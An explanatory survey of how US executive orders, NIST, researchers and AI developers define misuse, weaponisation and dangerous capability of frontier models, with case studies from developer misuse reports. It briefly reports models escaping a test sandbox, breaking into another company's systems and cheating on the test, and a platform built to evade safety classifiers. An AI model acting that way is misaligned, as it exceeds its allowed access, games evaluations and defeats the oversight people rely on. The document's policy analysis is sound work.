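# How governments and commentators define misuse and weaponisation of frontier AI models

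## What the words refer to and why their meaning is disputed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models underlie assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and can write text and computer code, answer technical questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Much of the public debate about the harm people might do with them centres on the words "misuse" and "weaponisation", neither of which has a settled meaning. An official who warns of weaponisation may be thinking of a gang that uses a model to break into a bank, or of an army that uses one to pick targets. Sometimes the official means only that a model could do such things, although nobody has yet used it to do them.

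### Models, weights and safeguards

Developers train a model by feeding huge quantities of text, images and other data through a network of simple calculating units. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to improve the outputs. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, study it or train it further.

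Which models count as "frontier" changes as AI improves. A model at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. Bengio and colleagues use the term loosely, for "particularly capable general-purpose AI", but governments need firmer criteria for their rules. US presidents have tried the amount of computation used in training (Executive Order 14110, in 2023) and skill at cyber operations (Executive Order 14409, in 2026).

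On either test, the word leaves out much of the AI that armies already use. Ukraine's forces, for example, use models that run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, according to Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* (2026). In a paper on international security, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, distinguishes systems capable of broad intellectual work, which are the paper's subject, from narrow applications such as image recognition or the last phase of targeting. The company adds that this boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised jobs, so the distinction may not last.

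Developers give people access to a model in one of two ways. They can keep the weights on computers they control and let users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Bengio and colleagues list finer gradations, from models that no outsider can access to releases that include the training data and code. The most important distinction for misuse is whether the weights leave the developer's computers.

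Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from causing harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. Users try to get round these safeguards by "jailbreaking", or wording a request so that the model complies anyway. Bengio and colleagues found that the success rate of such attacks was falling but still relatively high. Filters and monitoring protect a model only when it runs where the developer can see it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filters off and train the refusals away, and the developer cannot see this happen or recall the copy. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Theft would expose a closed model in the same way, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed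 case as of December 2025.

### Dual-use and CBRN

"Dual-use" is older than these other terms, and its meaning has changed. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control now apply it to anything with both civilian and military uses. In debates about technology and society, it has the wider meaning of something made for a good purpose that people can turn to a harmful one its makers did not intend. A voice-cloning program that someone uses to fake a candidate's confession before an election is dual-use in this wider sense, even if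 no army has a use for it. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" without mentioning armed forces or peaceful purposes, as a large, broadly applicable model that performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and refers to weapons and materials that could harm very many people at once. The usual fear is that an AI model might guide a beginner through work that now takes a trained specialist. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Officials normally list cyberattacks separately because their damage can range from a nuisance to a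 national emergency.

### One model and a hospital

A hypothetical case shows how much the terms differ. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and its testers notice that the model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. Given the code of a widely used patient-records program, it finds a vulnerability unknown to the vendor and writes a short program to exploit it. For some weeks afterwards, the model stays on the company's servers and nobody outside the test team asks it about hospitals.

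Then the company opens the model to the public. A criminal signs up, poses as a security consultant, obtains a list of flaws in one hospital's systems and locks the patients' records until the hospital pays. This part of the example is partly based on real events. Boulanin and colleagues cite an August 2025 report by Anthropic that criminals had used its model, Claude, to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write the threatening notes.

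Another hospital's own security staff type in nearly the same request, receive nearly the same list, and use it to fix the security holes. Later, an army's cyber unit gets hold of the model and uses it to shut down a hospital's records system in enemy-held territory.

The criminal, the hospital's staff and the soldiers are hard to tell apart by their requests. A safeguard that looks only at the request will help all of them or refuse all of them, which is why defenders' access has become a separate complaint. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, raises the questions of how long an authorised American defender has to wait for the best available tool and how often models refuse approved defensive work. According to the commentary, nobody currently measures the waiting time.

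| Moment | Dangerous capability | Misuse | Weaponisation | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer merely has the model | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| A criminal extorts a hospital | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Hospital staff repair their own system | Yes | No, unless the developer's rules forbid it | Disputed | No |
| An army attacks a hospital's records | Yes | Disputed | Yes, on most readings | Yes |

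The model has the dangerous capability throughout, whether the repair team or the criminal is using it. Misuse begins with the criminal. Whether the army also misuses the model depends on the definition. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as intentionally using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. By that definition, the army's attack is misuse if the developer opposed such operations, but not if the developer sold the model for them. Bengio and colleagues define "malicious use" as using something to cause harm intentionally. Read literally, that covers the attack whatever the developer wanted, as well as much lawful warfare.

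The column for weaponisation is the least settled. Gupta and Reddie propose a definition that covers either the "intentional employment" of an AI system for harm or its "objective immediate capability" to cause it, and they give the production of previously unknown software exploits as an example of such a capability. By that definition, the model was already weaponised when it was on the developer's servers, and it still is when the hospital's staff use it to fix their own network. A reader who thinks weaponisation is something a person does would say it began only when the criminal used the model, or perhaps when the army did. The start of military use is easier to date, but military use doesn't have to involve harm, since it would include soldiers only patching the software in their own field hospitals.

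### Four questions behind every definition

Anyone who defines these terms has to decide what to judge: an act, an ability, a product or a purpose. A prosecutor judges an act, so has no case involving the hospital model until the criminal logs in. A safety tester judges an ability and can report a concern in the first week. Export officials mostly judge products, and may withhold them from a whole class of buyers without asking what any one buyer would do. Purpose separates the repair team from the extortionist, but it is the hardest of the four to see from outside. A single document can use more than one of these tests. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a model's ability to bring it under voluntary arrangements for early government access, and also directs the attorney general's attention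 to people who commit a particular act, breaking into a computer with AI. The order also has officials help rural hospitals obtain such models where appropriate, so the ability that brings a model under the early-access arrangements is also the reason to give it to the repair team.

A definition of misuse also has to specify an actor. Ordinary usage assumes a user with bad intentions, but the developer who released the model and a government that buys it are also actors. In some cases, no person intended the harm. For example, a software firm might tell an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to fix a fault, and the agent might break into a hospital's network to fetch a file it needs. Boulanin and colleagues would class the damage as an accident, and Bengio and colleagues treat malfunctions, including loss of control over AI systems, as separate from malicious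 use. A law that covered only misuse would not apply to this case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure*, a commentary on an unintended cyberattack, objects to policy that covers only human misuse, because models can inflict harm on their own. It also warns that rules tied to a model's release do not cover models that a company runs only internally.

Definitions also differ on which harms count. The extortion might cost the hospital money, expose its patients' histories, delay operations or kill someone. Gupta and Reddie include physical, digital and psychological harm, as well as a decisive advantage in conflict, so their definition would cover all these effects and a large propaganda campaign too. Some American legislators instead count only harm above a fixed number of casualties or amount of damage. The extortion of one hospital would probably fall below that threshold,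 however badly it harmed the patients.

Finally, compared with what? Criminals attacked hospitals before there were frontier models. Boulanin and colleagues raise the point against their own subject: people can turn machetes and cars to violence, and the terrorist organisation ISIS favoured Toyota pick-up trucks. Their answer is that AI lowers the skill needed, lets attackers work at a larger scale and may open new ways to do harm. Researchers try to put a figure on the difference by subtraction:

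marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

One way to measure marginal risk is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with only the internet, for example. The result depends heavily on the baseline, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 amateur gangs attack hospitals in a year. Two succeed without the model. Ten would succeed with it, but hospital staff use the same model to fix security flaws, which reduces the number to six. The marginal risk is four successful attacks. But if an older open-weight model already lets five gangs succeed, the new one adds only one, and its developer can call the release nearly harmless. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

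### Why the wording matters

The choice of words determines who must report. Under Executive Order 14110, a company developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about its training plans, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until officials set better criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations (10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). A different threshold would have changed which companies had to report without changing how dangerous any model was.

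Definitions also affect who can be denied access to a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals. According to Reuters (2026), the commerce secretary's letter based the order on fear of possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic then shut the models off for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. In the invented case, the repair team would have lost its tool because of what a foreign army might do with it. The meaning of "export" is also disputed. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

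Who is blamed depends on how the act is defined. If a criminal attacks the hospital with a downloaded model whose safeguards someone else has removed, the criminal, the person who altered the model and the developer who published it have all contributed. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for such modified models. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the roles are reversed, with a developer trying to restrict what a government does.

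Gupta and Reddie think that leaving "weaponization" undefined causes problems of its own. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw a four-month-old rule on the export of chips and model weights, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss the dangers the rule was meant to prevent. Gupta and Reddie believe that no stable standard of evidence constrained the withdrawal because nobody had specified the danger. A change of president explains the reversal at least as well. A definition would hardly have bound the new administration, but it would have given critics a standard for judging the withdrawal.

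### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers of the largest models.
- **15 January 2025:** The Commerce Department issues a rule that extends export controls from chips to model weights.
- **20 January 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the January export rule.
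- **August 2025:** Anthropic reports that criminals used Claude for large-scale data theft and extortion.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on models with advanced cyber abilities.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny foreign nationals its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
- **26 June 2026:** News breaks that the department has cleared Mythos 5 for listed partners, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

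## Misuse: harmful use, unlawful use or use against the developer's rules

People usually define misuse of an AI model in one of three ways: causing or trying to cause harm with it, breaking the law with it, or breaking the developer's terms for users. A criminal who uses a model to hold a hospital to ransom meets all three definitions, so the differences between them seldom come up in discussions of ordinary crime. They matter in cases that meet only one or two of the definitions, which include much of what developers now report as misuse.

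### The wording of each test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines misuse by harm. The glossary in the second public draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), defines misuse risk as a risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". This is partly circular because it contains the word "misused", but "deliberately" excludes accidents. In the introduction, NIST considers only harm to public safety or national security. It must understand public safety broadly, since its examples range from chemical weapons to sexual images of real people made without their consent.

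Bengio and colleagues in effect apply the same test to "malicious use", a term they use interchangeably with misuse and describe as cases "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". A failed attack counts under either wording, because the attacker was trying to do harm. Someone who relies on a model to write a medical leaflet and injures a patient through a mistake in it has not misused the model, because the harm was not deliberate.

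NIST wants developers to apply this test before any misuse occurs, by drawing up "threat profiles" that set out who might use the model maliciously, for what task, in what way, and how harm would follow. Developers therefore have to guess the intentions of people who aren't yet users, and NIST concedes that imitating such people realistically is difficult. For incidents after release, it recommends that organisations define the category of misuse events they will report, so two companies could follow the advice and publish figures that aren't comparable.

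The clearest recent text on the legal test is section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed in June 2026. In it, President Trump tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of three existing statutes, on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, along with any other federal criminal laws that apply. The targets are people who use AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", or who use it during such a break-in to further another crime. The section creates no new offence and doesn't contain the word "misuse". A prosecutor still has to prove the break-in, as in a case without AI. The relevant authorisation is permission to enter the computer, which the AI model's developer usually can't give.

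Developers mostly judge misuse by whether a use breaks their own rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes new kinds of actors "misusing Claude in violation of our Usage Policy and terms of service". The company says its Usage Policy prohibits designing and developing weapons. A separate Supported Regions Policy bars users in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, including China, Russia and Iran.

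These rules prohibit much more than criminal law does. In one of Anthropic's cases, a contractor in China used Claude to draft a specification for a system that intercepts torpedoes. The work was defensive and presumably lawful where the contractor lives, but it broke both policies. The rules also prohibit some uses that harm nobody. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a Russian team that was writing software for attack drones. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs, but even those jobs broke the rules because Anthropic doesn't serve Russia.

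The table applies the tests to four cases.

| Case | Harm test | Legal test | Rules test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists seek help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible | Unproven | Possibly lawful | Misuse |
| A security tester writes an exploit with the system owner's permission | Not misuse | Not misuse | Depends on the developer |
| Foreign operatives run covert influence campaigns | Misuse if deceiving the public is a harm | Depends on the country and the method | Misuse |
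| A company trains a rival model on another model's answers | Disputed | Lawful in itself, though some of the methods may not be | Misuse |

### What Anthropic counted as misuse

Anthropic's report, published on 10 September 2026, is among the most detailed public records of what a developer treats as misuse. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The actors included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases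 it had found and says they are not typical, so they can't show how common misuse is.

No single test covers all seven areas. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, which is misuse by any standard. In another case, the wrong was deception for profit. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and at least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic also describes five research projects under "biological misuse", but says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Under NIST's definition, these projects would not yet count as misuse, because no intention to harm is known.

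The amount of harm that followed also varies from case to case. The thefts are well documented for a company's account of its own customers. There is less evidence of harm in the weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. A French advertising agency put at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those that the investigators identified drew little response from real readers. For a platform built to manipulate elections in Malaysia, the audience figures came from the operators' own dashboards, and Anthropic couldn't verify them. A developer can see what a user asked its model to do but often can't see what the user did with the result. Victims' reports don't reliably provide that information, because,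 as Bengio and colleagues note, embarrassment or fear of further harm makes some people and institutions reluctant to report fraud and abuse involving AI.

Outsiders can check only some of this. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian operations abroad, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. In the biological cases, the company withholds the countries, the institutions, the techniques and most of the agents because it says naming the scientists could expose them to harm. That may well be right, but it means readers must rely on Anthropic's account. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* called the malicious uses "alleged", which fairly describes most of them.

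In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI, because there is now clear evidence that some people will. He is plainly right about hacking and fraud. The biological cases support only the weaker claim that scientists with links to foreign states are doing research with dangerous applications and are willing to hide who they are to use American models for it.

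### The chikungunya grant application

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous biology, blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The research concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months. The applicants proposed to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system, build them into infectious copies, and pass these through live animals, keeping the most harmful variants from each round. Biologists call this gain-of-function research. Anthropic accepts that similar work could help develop better vaccines and treatments. It could also help someone make a more dangerous virus, and because chikungunya already circulates in nature, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from a normal outbreak.

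Anthropic doesn't name any law that the applicants broke. Whether they broke one would depend on the country, which Anthropic has not disclosed. The investigators became suspicious because the application suggested civilians were pursuing the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. They then found that the request belonged to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform ran its traffic through American infrastructure to get round Anthropic's regional blocks, and its developers had built a mechanism to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

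The breach of the rules is clear, but the intention to harm has to be inferred. Military institutes also study dangerous viruses for defensive reasons, and scientists who cannot legitimately get access to a model have a motive to disguise themselves whatever they are working on. However, the platform's developers set out to defeat filters that they knew were stopping their customers, which goes beyond wanting to use a good product in a country where it isn't allowed.

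The request was blocked and Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit outputs of the same research, which described the changes to the virus as a loss rather than a gain of function. Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Deciding whether this was misuse in NIST's sense would require knowing the laboratory's purpose, which an AI company is unlikely to learn from a chat log.

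### Permission to break in

Suppose a hospital pays a security tester to attack its network, and the tester uses a model to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The request may look harmful, but the tester means no harm and, with the hospital's permission, is not accessing anything "without authorization". NIST lists an authorised attempt to compromise a real computer system among the ways to measure misuse risk, because it closely matches what an attacker would do.

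A hospital that hires a tester can permit an attack on its own network, but it cannot waive the AI developer's terms. The developer may still forbid the request, or block it because its filter has no access to the tester's contract. Testers who attack the model itself to check its safeguards need the developer's permission. NIST recommends that developers promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow a published policy for disclosing flaws. It also suggests that developers consider waiving their terms of service altogether for organised teams of testers.

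Developers cannot easily verify that a user is acting in good faith, though. Many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. According to Anthropic, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a developer could not have relied on the attacker's history of legitimate payments to judge whether their next request was in good faith.

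### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that used ChatGPT. The Russian operatives ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they recruited local people who seem not to have known whom they were working for, and that much of what the centre published was the recruits' own research. The operatives also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly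 100 articles.

OpenAI banned the accounts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI's report on an earlier Russian campaign, sets out its standard for doing so. It defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal their identity or intentions. An operation can meet this definition without involving a crime. Section 4 of the executive order does not cover an operative who plants false stories but breaks into no computer. Laws on forgery, elections or foreign agents might apply, but they differ from country to country, and these campaigns crossed several borders.

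The harm is harder to establish than the deception. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes internal reports, written with ChatGPT, in which the operatives said that news outlets had picked up their stories and that one had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. The operatives had a reason to exaggerate to their bosses, so OpenAI looked into the impact itself. It found that campaigns to place false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. This finding concerns audience size and doesn't establish that anyone changed an opinion or a vote.

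The Russian accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mostly for those reports to superiors. Drafting a progress report is ordinary office work and harms nobody in itself. It becomes misuse only because of the campaign it serves, which a reader of the draft might not recognise. If one of the local researchers had asked ChatGPT to tidy up an honest article, the request would have been made in good faith but would still have helped a Russian operation. A definition based on intent therefore has to specify whether it means the intent of the person typing or of the person who set the task.

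### Training a rival on another model's answers

Developers routinely distil models by training a smaller "student" model on a large "teacher" model's answers to many questions, which gives them a cheaper model with some of the teacher's ability. Anthropic calls this a legitimate training method and reserves the term "illicit distillation" for an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. By its count, seven laboratories based in China had mounted such campaigns against Claude since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

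On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies took up the complaint, accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build a competitor. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

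Anthropic describes distillation campaigns run through networks of fake accounts that used stolen credit cards, login credentials and API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service. Using a stolen card is a crime whatever the thief buys with it, so the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes named in section 4 could apply to some of these campaigns. Section 4 fits them awkwardly, because it targets people who use AI to break into computers, while a distiller uses false credentials to gain access to an AI. A laboratory can also avoid most of the fraud by buying transcripts from a reseller that has already collected them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime did this, among other things. A company that only buys transcripts may never have agreed to the developer's terms.

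Distillation is also not obviously misuse under the harm test. The distiller wants a better model, and the most direct loss is commercial and falls on the developer, which is not what NIST means by harm to public safety. Anthropic argues that the danger is wider because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about them. That would make distillation a source of risk, but no more a deliberate attempt to cause harm than publishing an open-weight model is.

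Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from Moonshot's model. Some of the requests contained sensitive information that the customers had never agreed to send to an American company. If the account is accurate, this is a better example of harm than the copying, because it more immediately injured people who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic nonetheless gives the copying much more space.

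When misuse means breaking a developer's rules, the developer writes the rules, enforces them and judges whether they have been broken. It also has an interest in calling its competitors' conduct misuse. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised the general problem in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), saying that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

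### Whether intent should decide

One solution would be to define misuse by intent alone. NIST and Bengio and colleagues already come close to this by using the word "deliberately", and there are good reasons for it. In the hospital example, only purpose separated the security staff from the extortionist. A definition based on intent also covers an attacker whose rocket fails, but not a user whose honest mistake hurts someone. It protects research too. Stiefel points out that most advanced biological knowledge has legitimate applications, and he doesn't think dual-use risks are a reason to stop the work.

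A company can only infer a user's intentions from their prompts, and Anthropic writes that in highly technical dual-use areas it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". People who announce a plan to cause harm tend to be less sophisticated, while capable groups divide their work into innocent-looking pieces. In the dating-app case, the operator's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion service, and no single conversation revealed that the operator was deceiving customers for money.

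Sometimes even the user doesn't know that their work serves a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An interview with one of these researchers, let alone a scan of their prompts, would have revealed no intention to harm.

Those who want to keep intent in the definition reply that developers can infer it from conduct, as juries do, and can examine conduct over weeks and across accounts. The strongest support for this is the case of a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes. Anthropic says that each request seemed mundane, but together they included emails that disguised the final customer and briefings that described the whole exercise as a way round European trade controls.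 Anthropic also looked for this kind of behaviour in a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It has since extended its automatic detection to what it calls "high-risk behavioral indicators".

Patterns of use are better evidence of intent than single prompts, but often they are evidence only of evasion. A virologist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to disguise their connection to use Claude, whether they want to develop a vaccine or a weapon. If Anthropic then treats the disguise as a sign of bad intent, it is relying on evidence that its own regional policy helped to produce. The procurement manager's briefings are much more persuasive than a disguised connection alone because they state a purpose.

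The problem is worse when few users mean harm, because even an accurate detector can then flag mostly harmless people. Suppose that 100,000 people use a model for biology and ten of them mean harm. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others will flag about 1,009 people, fewer than one in a hundred of whom will be dangerous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone has to review such cases by hand, so the company must keep records of what its users write, which some customers pay it not to do.

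Anthropic concludes that filters cannot both allow the good uses of frontier biology and prevent the bad ones, and that the only safe course is to offer such abilities through programmes for trusted users. NIST lists a similar measure, limiting the riskiest capabilities to users who are less likely to misuse them. Such programmes largely assess who a person is, which is easier to check than what the person intends. Some decisions will still be wrong. A virologist at a foreign military institute would probably be refused even for work on a vaccine, and an approved researcher who later turned malicious would start with better access than any stranger.

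## Dangerous capability: what a model can do, whatever anyone intends

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would enable severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Misuse requires someone to do something wrong, but a tester can discover a dangerous capability before anyone has, as in the hospital example.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The guide compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder towards a gate, which is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. The rungs are the attacker's existing resources, such as money, training, materials or staff, and a model can add a few more. For example, it can explain how to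 enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges. A state laboratory might need only one more rung, while a beginner with the same model would still be far from the gate. So whether a capability is dangerous depends on who has the model and what they want to do, although officials and companies often write as if it depended only on the model.

CSIS also separates dangerous capability from misalignment, which is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended. A model can be misaligned but harmless, or can help a criminal by doing exactly what it was told. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that involved both problems. Models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and, without being asked to, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

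### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The company reported that Mythos had found "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major software infrastructure and had exploited some of them. According to *After Mythos*, a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, these included bugs that had escaped extensive review for decades. Within days, senior federal financial officials met the heads of major US banks to discuss the model. They were responding to its abilities and didn't need evidence that a customer had used them.

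Finding real flaws is in some ways better evidence than a high score on a test. A test's answers may have been in the model's training data, but a flaw that nobody knew about can't have been, and the software's maintainers can confirm that it exists. But a list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed, how much experts helped it, or how it would do against a network whose owners were watching for intruders.

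Anthropic could have built a model capable of hacking without intending to. A July 2026 commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that advanced hacking skills emerge when developers train models as software engineers. It predicts something similar in biology, where the leading laboratories want models to help with research and the same skills would probably help criminals and hostile states. If that is right, good intentions alone won't prevent developers from creating dangerous capabilities, because the dangerous skills come with the useful ones.

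### The 2023 definition

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, would have covered a model like Mythos. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" begins with the kind of model it means: one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at seriously dangerous tasks. The text in the Federal Register gives three examples of how a model might qualify:

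- by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities;
- by permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The list is introduced by "such as by", so other abilities could also count. The weapons example compares what non-experts can do with and without the model, but the cyber example includes no such comparison, so a model could qualify under it even if criminals already had equally good tools. The example about evading control doesn't specify who does the evading. It could be a person who uses the model to deceive the authorities, or it could be the model itself, which would then be dangerous even without a human user.

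Models meet the order's definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". The argument for this clause is that safeguards don't remove a model's abilities. A user may jailbreak the model, a thief may copy the weights, or the developer may loosen the filters. The argument against it is that a closely guarded model gets the same label as one that anyone can download and alter. That would be a serious fault in a rule that banned models, but the order's label led mainly to reporting. The reports had to describe the developer's safety measures, so officials could still distinguish between the two.

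The reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations isn't part of the definition. It appears in a later section, as a stopgap until the commerce secretary set a better test. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until there is a model. The order also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Such a cluster, running flat out, would reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days:

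10<sup>26</sup> operations ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds

The definition and the threshold could therefore cover different models. A developer would have to report a very large model with no dangerous skills, but might not have to report a smaller one that was expert at hacking. This mismatch is one argument against defining danger by computation. The much lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences partly addressed the problem, since a specialised biology model can be worrying even when trained with a thousandth of the computation.

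The reports were compulsory under the Defense Production Act. Until official testing guidance was ready, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to help non-state groups with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

### The 2026 order and its hidden threshold

Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, addresses a narrower range of dangers. It uses the term "covered frontier model" but doesn't define it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Instead, section 3(a) tells officials to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what level of ability makes a model covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, must make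 that decision in consultation with other officials.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that count | CBRN, cyber, evading human control, and others as serious | Cyber only |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce secretary | Director of the NSA |
| Is the threshold public? | Yes | No |
| What the developer does | Must report plans, security and test results | May give the government early access |
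| Safeguards | Do not take a model out of the definition | Not mentioned |

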